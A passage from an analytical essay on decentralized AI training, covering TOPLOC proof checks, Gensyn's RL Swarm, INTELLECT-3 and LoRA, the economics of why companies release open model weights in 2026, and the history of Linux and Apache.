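A dishonest contributor could save money by running a smaller model and claiming that QwQ had written the answers. Prime Intellect could catch this by repeating all the work, but that would make the contributors unnecessary. It instead used TOPLOC, a check that takes less computation (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, *TOPLOC*, 2025).

Just before a language model chooses a token, it produces a long list of numbers called the final hidden state. Every 32 tokens, the contributor's program records the 128 largest numbers in that list. The validator runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the largest numbers it gets with the recorded ones. If the contributor used a different model, prompt or level of rounding, the numbers will differ.

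TOPLOC compares only the largest numbers in the list and allows small differences, because different GPUs round their results slightly differently. An ordinary checksum wouldn't work because it changes completely if a single digit changes. Ong and colleagues found that rounding mostly affects the small numbers and barely changes the largest ones.

TOPLOC also compresses the record by turning it into a polynomial. For example, the points (1, 5) and (2, 7) both lie on the line y = 2x + 3, so a program can store the 2 and the 3 instead of all four numbers. TOPLOC similarly stores 128 pairs of positions and values as 128 coefficients. The validator works out the positions itself and uses the polynomial to recover the values. The whole proof takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262,000 bytes for the full hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

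Checking text is up to 100 times faster than generating it. A model generates tokens one at a time because each depends on the ones before it, but the validator already has the whole text and can process all the tokens at once. Validators can save more time by checking a random sample of files. If they check one file in ten, a contributor who cheats on 20 files has a 12% chance of going undetected.

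A contributor could cheat by having a small model write the answer, then running the text through QwQ once to produce a valid proof. To catch this, the validator checks how likely QwQ was to generate those tokens. A formula assigns problems based on the contributor's network address and the round number, so contributors can't choose easy ones.

In Ong and colleagues' experiments, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. A purely cryptographic proof would give a stronger guarantee, but they calculate that one such method would take about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

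TOPLOC shows that the right model wrote the text, but not that the contributor scored it honestly. Jaghouar and colleagues describe only a check that each score falls within the allowed range, so a contributor could perhaps have marked a wrong answer as right.

The system also required contributors to trust Prime Intellect, though Prime Intellect didn't have to trust them. The company ran the training cluster, the validators, the relay servers and the program that assigned the work. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledged that this created single points of failure and said they planned to move to a peer-to-peer design.

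### What the contributors got for their work

Epoch AI says that more than 800 nodes, or machines, generated attempts for INTELLECT-2, but far fewer people may have run them. Jaghouar and colleagues thank the contributors and list 18 names, two of which look like the authors' own accounts. If the list is close to complete, the average contributor ran more than 40 nodes.

After two weeks of training runs, the model had barely improved on the one Alibaba had released for free. The table shows the percentage scores on five tests.

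| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, AIME 2024 | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| Competition mathematics, AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| Programming, LiveCodeBench | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| Science, GPQA-Diamond | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| Following instructions, IFEval | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

AIME has 30 questions a year, so the largest gain amounts to about two-thirds of a question. The average change across the five tests is half a point. The model also failed to learn to use as many thinking tokens as the user requested. Training deducted 0.3 points from its reward for every 1,000 tokens it was off target, but Jaghouar and colleagues say the runs were too short for this to work.

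Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) explains that large gains were hard to achieve because Alibaba had already trained QwQ extensively with reinforcement learning. That is a good reason not to blame the decentralized network, since a central cluster might have done no better. But it also suggests that outsiders can't keep improving a finished model indefinitely, because each round of reinforcement learning may make the model harder to improve. QwQ was less stable in training than another model built on the same pretrained base, and Jaghouar and colleagues suspect that its earlier reinforcement learning was the cause.

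### A swarm of separate models

Gensyn tried a looser kind of cooperation in RL Swarm. Each participant trains a separate model and shares only the problems, the correct answers, and the text of the model's attempts. Nobody has to send 62 gigabytes of weights, and participants can use different models and hardware.

In *Sharing is Caring*, Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025) trained eight copies of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on logic, arithmetic and other puzzles for 2,000 rounds. In each round, every model trained on attempts at eight problems, and the researchers varied how many of those came from other models.

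| Problems attempted by the model itself | Problems attempted by others | Total reward | Compared with no sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 562 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 2 | 854 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 6 | 946 | 1.68 |

An even mix of their own and shared attempts nearly doubled the models' total reward, even though each model generated only half as many attempts. With more sharing, the models repeatedly learned and then forgot. Amico and colleagues think the better models were picking up bad answers from the worse ones, and that too few new attempts were entering the pool.

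Some of the benefit probably came from better selection. Models that shared could discard groups of attempts that were useless for training and choose more useful ones from the pool, while models that worked alone had to use everything they produced. A fairer comparison would let a lone model generate extra attempts and discard the useless ones too, as INTELLECT-2 did.

Gensyn also ran an open version with thousands of participants, many using ordinary computers. After about 175 rounds, models of the same 0.5-billion-parameter type did better in the swarm than when trained alone. A newer Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters did about equally well either way. Amico and colleagues suggest that better selection of shared attempts might help stronger models, but their experiment didn't test this.

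Even if it did, the participants would end up with thousands of small models instead of one good one. Kimi K3 has 5,600 times as many parameters as each of the models in Gensyn's experiment. RL Swarm is an interesting way to learn, but it is far from producing a model that could rival a frontier lab's.

### Prime Intellect's return to one cluster

Prime Intellect again used a released base model for INTELLECT-3 in November 2025, but without outside contributors. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, fine-tuned Z.ai's 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air-Base on examples and then used reinforcement learning. They report that the work, including preliminary experiments, took two months on a cluster of 512 H200s. That is at most about 740,000 GPU-hours, or $1.5 million at $2.00 per GPU-hour.

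INTELLECT-3's results were much better than INTELLECT-2's. It beat Z.ai's own post-trained version of the same base by 8% on a programming test. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics tests it scored 90.8% and 88.0%, about level with GLM-4.6, a newer Z.ai model more than three times as large. Prime Intellect ran these evaluations itself, and it had several months longer than Z.ai to learn from other people's methods. Still, this is the best evidence in this section that an outside company can take a released base and make a better model than the base's developer did. The work required a rented cluster and a skilled team, but no pooling of computers.

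The earlier decentralized work helped with INTELLECT-3, which also trained on attempts generated with slightly outdated weights. Prime Intellect says it committed to this method while building INTELLECT-2. In a single cluster, the method keeps the chips busy when a few attempts take far longer than the rest. The system could also replace the weights partway through an attempt, so a newer version of the model finished what an older one had started.

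Senghaas and colleagues don't explain why they chose one cluster, but the model's size would have made an open network difficult. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 212 gigabytes, more than twice the memory of the four gaming cards that were enough for INTELLECT-2. Sending it at the same average speed would take 48 minutes per round. Even the 4-bit version of Kimi K3 would take more than five hours to send, and few people own the servers needed to run it.

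Contributors could split a large model across their machines, as Prime Intellect did in a later project to generate training data, but every token would then have to pass through several machines in turn. With eight machines and a delay of 50 milliseconds at each, a 10,000-token attempt would take over an hour. This delay might be acceptable because the network could work on many attempts at once, but the attempts would come from older weights.

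No larger decentralized run of this kind seems to have followed in 2026. Prime Intellect's list of announcements up to June shows the company moving in a different direction. In February it introduced Lab, a service that lets customers post-train models without managing the hardware, and in May it added hosted evaluations. Sacra's *Prime Intellect* also describes a marketplace where several suppliers rent out anything from one GPU to a whole cluster.

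This business has grown quickly. In July, Prime Intellect raised $130 million from investors including the venture arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell. Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026) gives the company's own figures of more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualized revenue. Palazzolo, in *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*, calls it a "neocloud", a term for newer companies that rent out AI chips, and puts its value at $1 billion. Thomas and colleagues mention that by October it was also hosting Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and selling access to it.

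Prime Intellect still helps limit the labs' power by publishing much of its software and offering services that make it easier for other companies to adapt released models. But its customers rely on it much as they would on any other cloud company. They seem to have been more willing to pay for convenient post-training than to pool their own computers.

### What one small team can do

Most teams that want to adapt a model don't need a cluster or a network. They can use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021. LoRA leaves the released weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted version is

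W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they have only 131,072 numbers, or 128 times fewer. The training program has to store and update only those, which greatly reduces the memory it needs. In 2023 Tim Dettmers and colleagues combined LoRA with 4-bit weights and fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory.

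Small additions seem to be enough for reinforcement learning too. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines found that LoRA could match full training even when B had one column and A one row. They argue that an attempt's score contains very little information, so a small addition can hold everything the model learns from that score.

Custom models can be cheaper still. *The model that didn't exist, so you made it yourself* (Sharma and Abid, 2026) describes a person who wanted a smaller version of a 9-billion-parameter model that rewrites instructions for an image generator. An AI agent had the large model answer 8,797 example requests, then trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model on the answers. This took $16 of computing. The new model runs without a GPU and gives valid output 99.7% of the time.

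LoRA could also make decentralized reinforcement learning more practical. If it reduced INTELLECT-2's updates by the same factor of 128, contributors would download the full model once and then about half a gigabyte per round. Each update would take 39 seconds to download on a 100-megabit connection instead of 83 minutes. But contributors would still need enough memory for the whole model, and LoRA also makes it easier for a small team to do the training without outside contributors.

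Pooled computers are most useful for long reinforcement learning runs that a team can't afford alone. A university group might not have $1.5 million for a run like INTELLECT-3 but might know many people with idle GPUs.

People can also pool training tasks, which may matter more. Prime Intellect's Environments Hub is a public collection of over 500 tasks with programs to score them, and INTELLECT-3 used only a small fraction of them. A chemist who writes a good set of problems could improve many models without owning a GPU. The problems also remain useful when a better base model comes out, whereas a machine's attempts at solving them help only one training run.

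### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

How far any of this can replace pretraining depends on whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or makes it use the ones it already has more reliably. Researchers usually test this by letting a model try a problem k times and counting it as solved if any attempt is right. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of solving the problem is

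1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Training can raise a model's score when it gets one attempt at each problem but lower its score when it gets many attempts. The table shows how this can happen, using invented success rates for two problems.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 1 attempt | 2% | 1% | 1.5% |
| After reinforcement learning, 1 attempt | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Base model, 256 attempts | 99% | 92% | 96% |
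| After reinforcement learning, 256 attempts | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants an answer straight away. But it can no longer solve problem B, and it can't solve anything the base model couldn't.

Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them when given many. The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests they could already have produced them. Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' mathematics scores, but Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to hard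 problems and found valid reasoning in most cases.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that most such experiments had stopped too early and covered too few subjects. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some of the puzzles, the original model failed at every attempt and the trained one nearly always succeeded. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where it was already good, training brought little or no improvement when the models were allowed many attempts.

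This is good evidence that longer training can do more than Yue and colleagues observed, but it isn't conclusive, because a model that fails 256 times might still succeed once in 10,000 attempts. The starting model had also already learned from DeepSeek R1's answers, so some of the abilities that emerged could have come from R1. In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), Fang Wu and colleagues examined the ProRL model and others, and found that reinforcement learning gave models some new correct solutions but that they generally lost more than they gained.

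Later experiments controlled more carefully what the model knew beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of made-up operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it to combine two of them. The model could then combine more than two, which it had never practised. Training it on worked examples of the same combinations didn't have this effect. So reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in new ways, at least when it already has each skill.

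Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on artificial problems. They found real gains from reinforcement learning when the practice problems were slightly too hard for the model. The models could also apply their reasoning to a new kind of setting, but only if pretraining had included some examples of it. About 1% of the pretraining data was enough.

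These results are more compatible than the original dispute suggests. GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails, so the base model has to succeed occasionally before training can help. Once it does, it can progress to slightly harder problems and eventually solve some that it couldn't solve at the start. Post-training can therefore take a released base model well beyond what its developer achieved with it, as INTELLECT-3 showed, but it works poorly where the base model has almost no relevant knowledge. For example, a community that wanted a model for a language missing from the pretraining data would need to do further pretraining first.

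A model can get past this limit by learning from another model's successes. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, did expand what a model could solve. Gensyn's method is similar in that a model can train on a shared answer it would almost never have written itself. Different models in a swarm might therefore learn things from one another that none could learn alone, which would be a better reason for pooling than gaining extra chips. Gensyn's controlled experiment used eight copies of one model, so it couldn't show whether this happens. Participants would also need several good models with different strengths, and for now those come from companies that can afford to pretrain them.

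## Whether developers will keep releasing weights

Companies that can afford to pretrain a model don't have to release its weights, and if they stop doing so, the open models already available will lose value as closed models improve. Mozilla estimates that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones can. If no new open models were released for twelve months and closed models kept improving at the same rate, that ratio would rise to about eight.

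Supporters of decentralized training expect developers to stop releasing weights because each release depends on a sponsor. Lambert wrote in *What comes next with open models* in March 2026 that "very few businesses have a real monetary reason to build open models". Yet companies published dozens of open models that year, so they must have gained something from doing so.

### When giving a model away pays

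A company has to decide whether to train a model and then whether to publish it. Let F be the cost of training, E what the company would earn by keeping the weights and selling access, and B what it gains by publishing, including any access it still sells. It will train and publish only if

B > E and B > F

Suppose a company can train a model for $1 billion, then earn $1.5 billion if it publishes the weights or $0.5 billion if it keeps them closed. It would publish them. If the model were good enough to earn $2 billion in exclusive sales, the company would keep the weights closed. If revenue were as in the first case but training cost $2 billion, the company would not train the model, because neither option would cover the cost. Releases can therefore end because models become more profitable to sell exclusively or because they become too expensive to train.

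Much of B usually comes from something else the company sells. Joel Spolsky, a programmer who blogged about the software business, explained the logic in 2002. Economists use the term complements for products that people tend to buy together, such as flights to Miami and hotel rooms there. Cheaper flights bring more guests, so hotel owners want airlines to compete until fares are as low as possible. Spolsky argued that smart technology companies try to turn the complements of their own products into commodities. In his Harvard lecture, Lambert lists this among the main reasons companies support open models.

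Nvidia fits the argument best, because running a model requires chips and, as Artzi observed, the company gains from having many customers too small to design their own. Turing Post reports that Bryan Catanzaro, who helps lead work on Nvidia's open Nemotron models, told Interconnects that the models' first purpose is to keep Nvidia in business.

In *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* (Interconnects, April 2026), Lambert described three ways this motive could fail. Nemotron might do so well that it annoys Nvidia's largest customers, the frontier labs. The labs might switch to their own chips, which would take away the profits that pay for Nemotron. Or Nvidia might decide that its models are good enough to keep to itself.

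Amazon has a similar reason, since it rents out computers and makes its own AI chips. It published Ergo, a model with about a trillion parameters, on 1 December. Lambert and Brand (2026) say in *Podcast #21* that nobody expected it, because Amazon had shut its main AI lab in July. According to Lambert, Amazon's chief executive had told investors that customers wanted a good open model and worried about depending on China. But Amazon also has a stake in Anthropic. In August, Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* gave such investments as the reason Amazon and Google were not doing more with open models. If Ergo's successors took customers from Anthropic's Claude, losses on Amazon's stake would offset some of its gains from those models.

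Spolsky's argument applies less well to Meta. Cheaper AI might help Meta sell more advertising, but it could get most of that benefit from models it kept to itself. The added benefit of publishing weights is the damage to competitors. Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* predicted in August that an open Muse Spark 1.2 would severely slow revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on selling tokens. But this is a good reason to publish only for a company that doesn't sell tokens itself, and Meta had started selling them in July, through what *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes as the company's first paid access to its models.

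Companies that are behind also publish weights to win users. Lambert (2026) finds in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that Western open models get far more use than Chinese ones of the same size and quality. A Chinese developer therefore has more to gain from letting American hosts sell its model, since many customers who would never send it their data will use the same weights on American servers. The motive weakens once the developer has enough customers of its own, or if the hosts win the customers and pay the developer nothing.

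The effect of openness on recruiting is harder to assess. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that publishing earns a company respect and helps it attract talented people. That may be true of DeepSeek, but Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, whom Lambert quotes, says most of the best researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. All four keep their best models closed. Meta has offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which suggests that openness alone isn't enough to recruit people.

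Governments may want their own country's models to spread too, and companies find it useful to agree with them. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, wants the centre of open-source AI to stay in the United States. A government can withdraw its support suddenly, most likely after an attack that used an open model.

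### What Meta released and what it kept

Meta built its reputation for openness on Llama, the family of models it began publishing in February 2023. In 2026 it changed direction twice.

| 2026 | Model | What Meta did with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | Kept them |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Kept them and began selling access |
| August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Published them under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence |
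| October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Kept them |
| October | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Published them under its own, stricter licence |

On 10 August, Meta released Glimmer, a small model trained on the answers of the closed Muse Spark. It also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan described as Meta's most advanced model on the market. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that these weights were to follow "in the next few weeks".

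Meta took 66 days to release the weights. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), dated 15 October, says that the model had extra safety training because of the risks of open weights. By then Meta had already launched Muse Spark 1.3 and, a few days earlier, Muse Wonder. Some observers thought Muse Spark Open was a version of 1.3 that the safety training had damaged. Lambert thinks it was much more likely the promised 1.2, with a loss of only about one point on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

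If he is right, Meta kept its promise, but the model that had been its best in August was no longer its best in October. Wang has since described this as the general policy. According to Kitson, Wang said Meta usually doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives.

A policy like this could work quite well for users. A two-month-old model from a lab near the frontier may be better than the newest model from a lab far behind. But Meta sets the delay and could extend it from two months to ten without breaking any promise.

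### Do companies close when they are ahead?

Meta kept Muse Spark's weights closed even though the model was behind its competitors. *Life After Llama* reports that it came fourth on the Intelligence Index in April with 52 points, behind models from Google and OpenAI with 57 and Anthropic with 53. It also did relatively badly at coding. This counts against the common claim that AI companies publish weights while they are behind and stop when they take the lead.

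The rule works better if "ahead" means ahead of the best released model, because under the earlier price formula a lab can charge customers only for that lead. If the best released model is as good as its own, the lab can earn very little by staying closed, so E is close to zero and publishing costs almost nothing. A company that is behind OpenAI but ahead of every released model can still charge for its lead.

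Here are six decisions from 2026. The comparisons are based mostly on Artificial Analysis's scores and Lambert's reading of them, except for Qwen4-Max, whose comparisons are Alibaba's own claims about coding.

| Model | Against the best closed models | Against the best open models | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, April | Behind | Probably slightly ahead | Kept |
| Muse Wonder Full, October | Behind Anthropic's best | Ahead | Kept |
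| Muse Spark Open, October | Well behind | Behind | Published |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October | Slightly behind | Ahead | Published after about two weeks |
| Qwen4-Max, November | Ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 | Ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kept |
| Ergo, December | About six months behind | Behind | Published |

The entry for Muse Spark is the least reliable. It relies on a score of 51 that GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models of the summer, received two months later on an index whose tests change between versions.

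Five of the six companies' decisions fit the revised rule, but six is a small sample, and the rule can't establish whether a company would have acted differently with a better or worse model. Alibaba comes closest to showing this, because it released weights for some models and withheld them for others within four months.

In August, Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and said it would publish the weights a week later (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Moonshot had promised the weights of the even larger Kimi K3 for the previous week, so withholding Qwen3.8-Max would have given Alibaba little exclusivity. Qwen4-Max, which came out on 16 November, is the same size, but Alibaba did not release its weights. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that the company claimed it beat Kimi K3.1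 Pro at coding, so this time Alibaba thought it had a better model than the free alternative.

Alibaba didn't raise its price when it launched Qwen4-Max without open weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) gives a price of $1.50 per million input tokens, while overseas customers had paid $2 for Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba may have wanted to stop other hosts from selling its model more than it wanted a higher margin. It runs one of China's largest cloud businesses and can serve Qwen4-Max on its own machines.

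Alibaba's record doesn't fit perfectly either. It kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025, when OpenAI's best model was clearly stronger, and Alderson noted in mid-2026 that the company was releasing some versions only through its paid service. EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026) reports that smaller Qwen4 models were due soon. If Alibaba publishes those, it will follow a pattern that Lambert expects to spread, in which more companies give away small models and fewer give away models near the frontier.

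### Why Moonshot still publishes

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the exception in the table. Moonshot released its weights even though it was better than any other open model and close to the best closed ones. Lambert and Brand say the company kept access to itself for about two weeks first, as more and more developers do.

Two weeks is a short time for a developer to have a model to itself. Moonshot launched its previous model, Kimi K3, on 16 July, promised the weights by 27 July and announced the successor 14 weeks after the launch. The planned period of exclusivity was therefore about 11% of the time that K3 was the company's best model. Moonshot seems to be relying more on its licence than on exclusivity. The licence gives it a claim on the revenue of large hosts. Lambert says that whether such agreements bring in enough money is a crucial question, and that outsiders don't know the answer.

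In April, he had expected financial pressure to hit the Chinese startups Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai first. A reader of Interconnects agreed but argued that Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek were safer because they had far more capital. By December, however, Alibaba had stopped releasing the weights of its flagship model, while Moonshot and Z.ai, which published GLM-5.3 in August, were still releasing theirs.

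Lambert and the reader were both thinking about F, the cost of training, and they may yet be right about it. But a rich company can also more easily sell a good model directly, which raises E, and having the money to train a model doesn't give it a reason to publish the result. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, is well funded but still publishes its models, under one of the most permissive licences. Commercial motives explain its behaviour least well, so it's hard to say what would make it stop.

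### Nvidia's coalition

Nvidia is the largest backer of open models outside China. Interconnects cites a reported $26 billion for the effort, and Lambert discussed with Catanzaro how to organize the 500 or more people working on it. For comparison, renting the chips for Covenant-72B would have cost about $660,000.

In 2026, Nvidia also set up the Nemotron Coalition to build frontier models with other companies. GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches Nemotron Coalition of AI labs to boost frontier models* lists eight founding members, including model developers such as Mistral AI and Thinking Machines Lab and companies that build on models, such as Cursor and Perplexity. They contribute data and expertise, but the training runs on Nvidia's cloud service, according to Nvidia. If Nvidia pulled out, the eight members would have to find another cluster.

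Nvidia publishes Nemotron's training data and recipe as well as its weights, which protects users better than an ordinary open-weight release. If Nvidia stopped releasing models, somebody else with enough chips could adapt the recipe and train the next version. Kimi or Qwen users in the same position would have to work out most of the method themselves.

Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November after 33 years as Nvidia's chief executive. Lambert wrote two days later that open models had been one of Huang's more ambitious personal bets and that their funding would very likely end, although Nvidia's financial interest in them hadn't changed. On 1 December the company announced Nemotron 4 Super for the first quarter of 2027. That is mildly reassuring, but work on the model must have begun long before Huang left, so the next budget will be a better test of whether the funding will continue.

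### A consortium or a state

Lambert doesn't think any single company will pay for open models forever. He expects the companies that rely on them will eventually have to fund one together. He estimates that a competitive model will soon cost billions of dollars to train, and that each member might pay a tenth of the cost, or a fiftieth if enough join. If the model cost $2 billion, that would be $200 million or $40 million each. In return, members could influence decisions such as the model's size, and would get the model early.

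If companies jointly fund an open model, companies that didn't pay can use it too. If 50 companies had agreed to pay $40 million each and one left, the other 49 could cover the shortfall for about $800,000 more apiece. The model would still be released, and the company that left could download it, losing only its influence and early access. Unless those are worth $40 million to the company, it is better off leaving, and every other member can make the same calculation.

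Linux has a similar problem and survives it. But a reader of Interconnects objected that companies sharing Linux compete on the products they build around it, whereas AI companies compete on the model itself. This objection is stronger for Mistral than for a bank or a carmaker that only wants to use the model. Lambert says his instinct is that such a project would fail, because training a model requires focus and a consortium has to please everybody. He still thinks it will happen, because the alternatives will run out.

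Non-profits and governments don't need to profit from releasing weights. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million and Nvidia committed $77 million to Ai2, the non-profit behind the fully open Olmo models. That $152 million is a lot for a research institute, but Lambert, who used to work at Ai2, writes that rising costs have already begun to push non-profits out of frontier-scale training. High-profile staff have left both Ai2 and Qwen.

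Switzerland paid for a model through its public universities. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, with weights, code and a training set that others can rebuild. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. By the usual rule of thumb, its pretraining took

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

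That is about 13 times as much as for Covenant-72B. At the speed and price assumed earlier, renting the chips would have cost roughly $9 million, though the Swiss already had a public supercomputer.

Apertus was never close to the frontier, and a parliament can cut a research budget as easily as a company can. But Apertus is funded by Swiss taxpayers, who have no advertising business to protect or cloud services to sell. If every company in the table closed its models for commercial reasons, that would be an argument for increasing Apertus's funding.

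### Would they all stop at once?

If one developer stops releasing weights, the loss does little harm as long as others continue. Meta published no major language model for about 16 months between Llama 4 in April 2025 and Glimmer, while DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba advanced open models far beyond what Llama had achieved.

If patrons decided independently, a handful would be enough. Suppose there are n of them, each with a chance q of stopping in a given year. Then the chance that all of them stop is qⁿ. With five patrons and a 30% chance for each, that is about 0.2%. But suppose there is also a chance s of some event that stops everybody. The total becomes

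s + (1 − s) × qⁿ

If s is 5%, the total is about 5.2% with five patrons and 5.0% with ten, so recruiting more patrons barely helps once they share a weakness.

Open-weight developers share several vulnerabilities. Nvidia pays for Nemotron, runs the coalition's cluster and provides about half of Ai2's grant, while the foundation of Huang and his wife donated the GPUs for Marin's largest run. A crisis at Nvidia could therefore hurt nearly all of these projects. The Chinese developers share a government. Alderson points out that China has merged competing state companies in rail, nuclear power and telecoms, and could do the same with its AI labs. Lambert and Brand worry that a single serious cyberattack by someone using a Chinese open model could lead Washington to cut off American access to all such models.

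American releases would now reduce that loss. Lambert wrote on 17 October that, without Muse Spark Open and Reflection's first model, Beam, more than 20 Chinese open models would be better than the best Western one. By December, Ergo was 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Raschka's figures. If every Chinese developer had stopped releasing weights that month, people could have kept using K3.1 Pro until an American company overtook it, perhaps a few months later. Money alone might not shorten the wait. Patel says American open-model companies are short of talent, and that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have all fallen behind the Chinese labs at times while spending more.

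Developers also influence one another's decisions to release weights. If a company keeps its models closed to protect its lead over the best free model, each release by a competitor weakens that reason. Moonshot's promise to release Kimi K3 may have made it easier for Alibaba to open Qwen3.8-Max. If Moonshot stopped releasing weights, Z.ai's next model might be the best one anyone could download, and Z.ai would have a much better reason to charge for it. Licence terms already seem to spread this way. Brand, who works at Prime Intellect, recalls that after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 "everyone switched to open licenses", and says everyone is now switching to licences that demand a share of revenue.

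On the other hand, the last company still releasing a good model would get all the attention, and every host would want to sell access to it. Nobody knows which effect is stronger. The releases of 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence of what the last one or two developers would do, because they happened while several strong developers were competing for the same users.

Well before anyone stops releasing weights, a more gradual retreat could hurt outsiders who want to build on released models. Interconnects reports that fewer developers are releasing base models, which projects like INTELLECT-3 need as a starting point. A company can withhold its base model and still advertise an open release, and most customers wouldn't notice, because they only want to run the finished product.

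Decentralized training would avoid some of these weaknesses. A network with thousands of contributors has no cloud business that would give it a reason to close a good model, and no chief executive whose resignation could end the funding. But Pluralis wants to charge for its models and withhold the weights, so they would be closed from the start by the standard used here. Covenant AI did publish its weights, but it relied on one cryptocurrency network for its income until it left that network. Both buy or borrow the same scarce chips as everyone else. For now, another project like Apertus would do more to sustain releases of capable weights than any decentralized run so far.

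## What open-source software did to dominant firms

In the best-known cases, open-source software weakened a company's hold on a market, but other large companies often ended up with the power it lost. People who worry about AI's dependence on a few patrons still often look to open source for reassurance. Linux, for example, has outlived several of the companies that helped pay for it. This history could support releasing weights, because companies paid for much of the code and anyone could keep a copy. It could also support decentralized training, because programmers could continue a project after its owner lost interest or changed the terms.

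### Linux and Apache

In the 1990s, banks and other large companies ran their most important programs on Unix, a family of operating systems that Sun Microsystems, IBM and Hewlett-Packard sold with their expensive machines. Linus Torvalds released the first version of Linux in 1991. It was free, worked much like Unix and ran on ordinary PCs. In *Open-Weight Déjà Vu* (2026), peteridah, who trained as an administrator of Sun's systems, recalls that people thought Linux was useful at a university but not for serious institutions.

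Many institutions later changed their minds, but the main losers were the Unix companies, not Microsoft. LinuxInsider reported that Linux servers brought in $5.7 billion in 2005 and quoted an analyst who said Linux had taken more of the market from Unix than from Windows. Internet News' *Linux Server Revenues Growing Faster Than Windows, Hit $2.4 Billion in 1Q12* (2012) puts Windows at 50.2% of the world's server revenue in early 2012, Linux at 20.7% and Unix at 18.3%. Revenue probably understates Linux use, because Unix servers cost far more and many owners installed Linux themselves.

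Linux was only part of the reason Unix declined. Windows ran on the same cheap hardware as Linux, and eWeek's *Windows Finally Beats Unix, But Linux Is Coming on Strong* (2006) reports that Windows had already overtaken Unix as the leading pre-installed server system. Oracle agreed to buy Sun, a Unix vendor, in 2009 for about $7.4 billion.

The largest fortunes went to companies that used Linux, such as Google, Amazon and Facebook, which no longer had to rent an operating system. As peteridah points out, some of them became far more powerful suppliers of computing than Sun ever was. Their customers do have one advantage over Sun's, because a program written for Linux will run on any of the big clouds with fairly small changes.

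Apache is a web server, the program that sends a site's pages to visitors' browsers. *The Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2000) describes how seven users of a free server from the University of Illinois grew frustrated when its developers stopped responding to their suggestions. They collected their own fixes and released them as Apache in 1995. Apache's share of public web servers rose from 31% in April 1996 to 55% in September 1999. A 1996 survey that also counted servers behind company firewalls put the combined share of all open-source servers at 7%, so Apache's early success was mostly on the public web.

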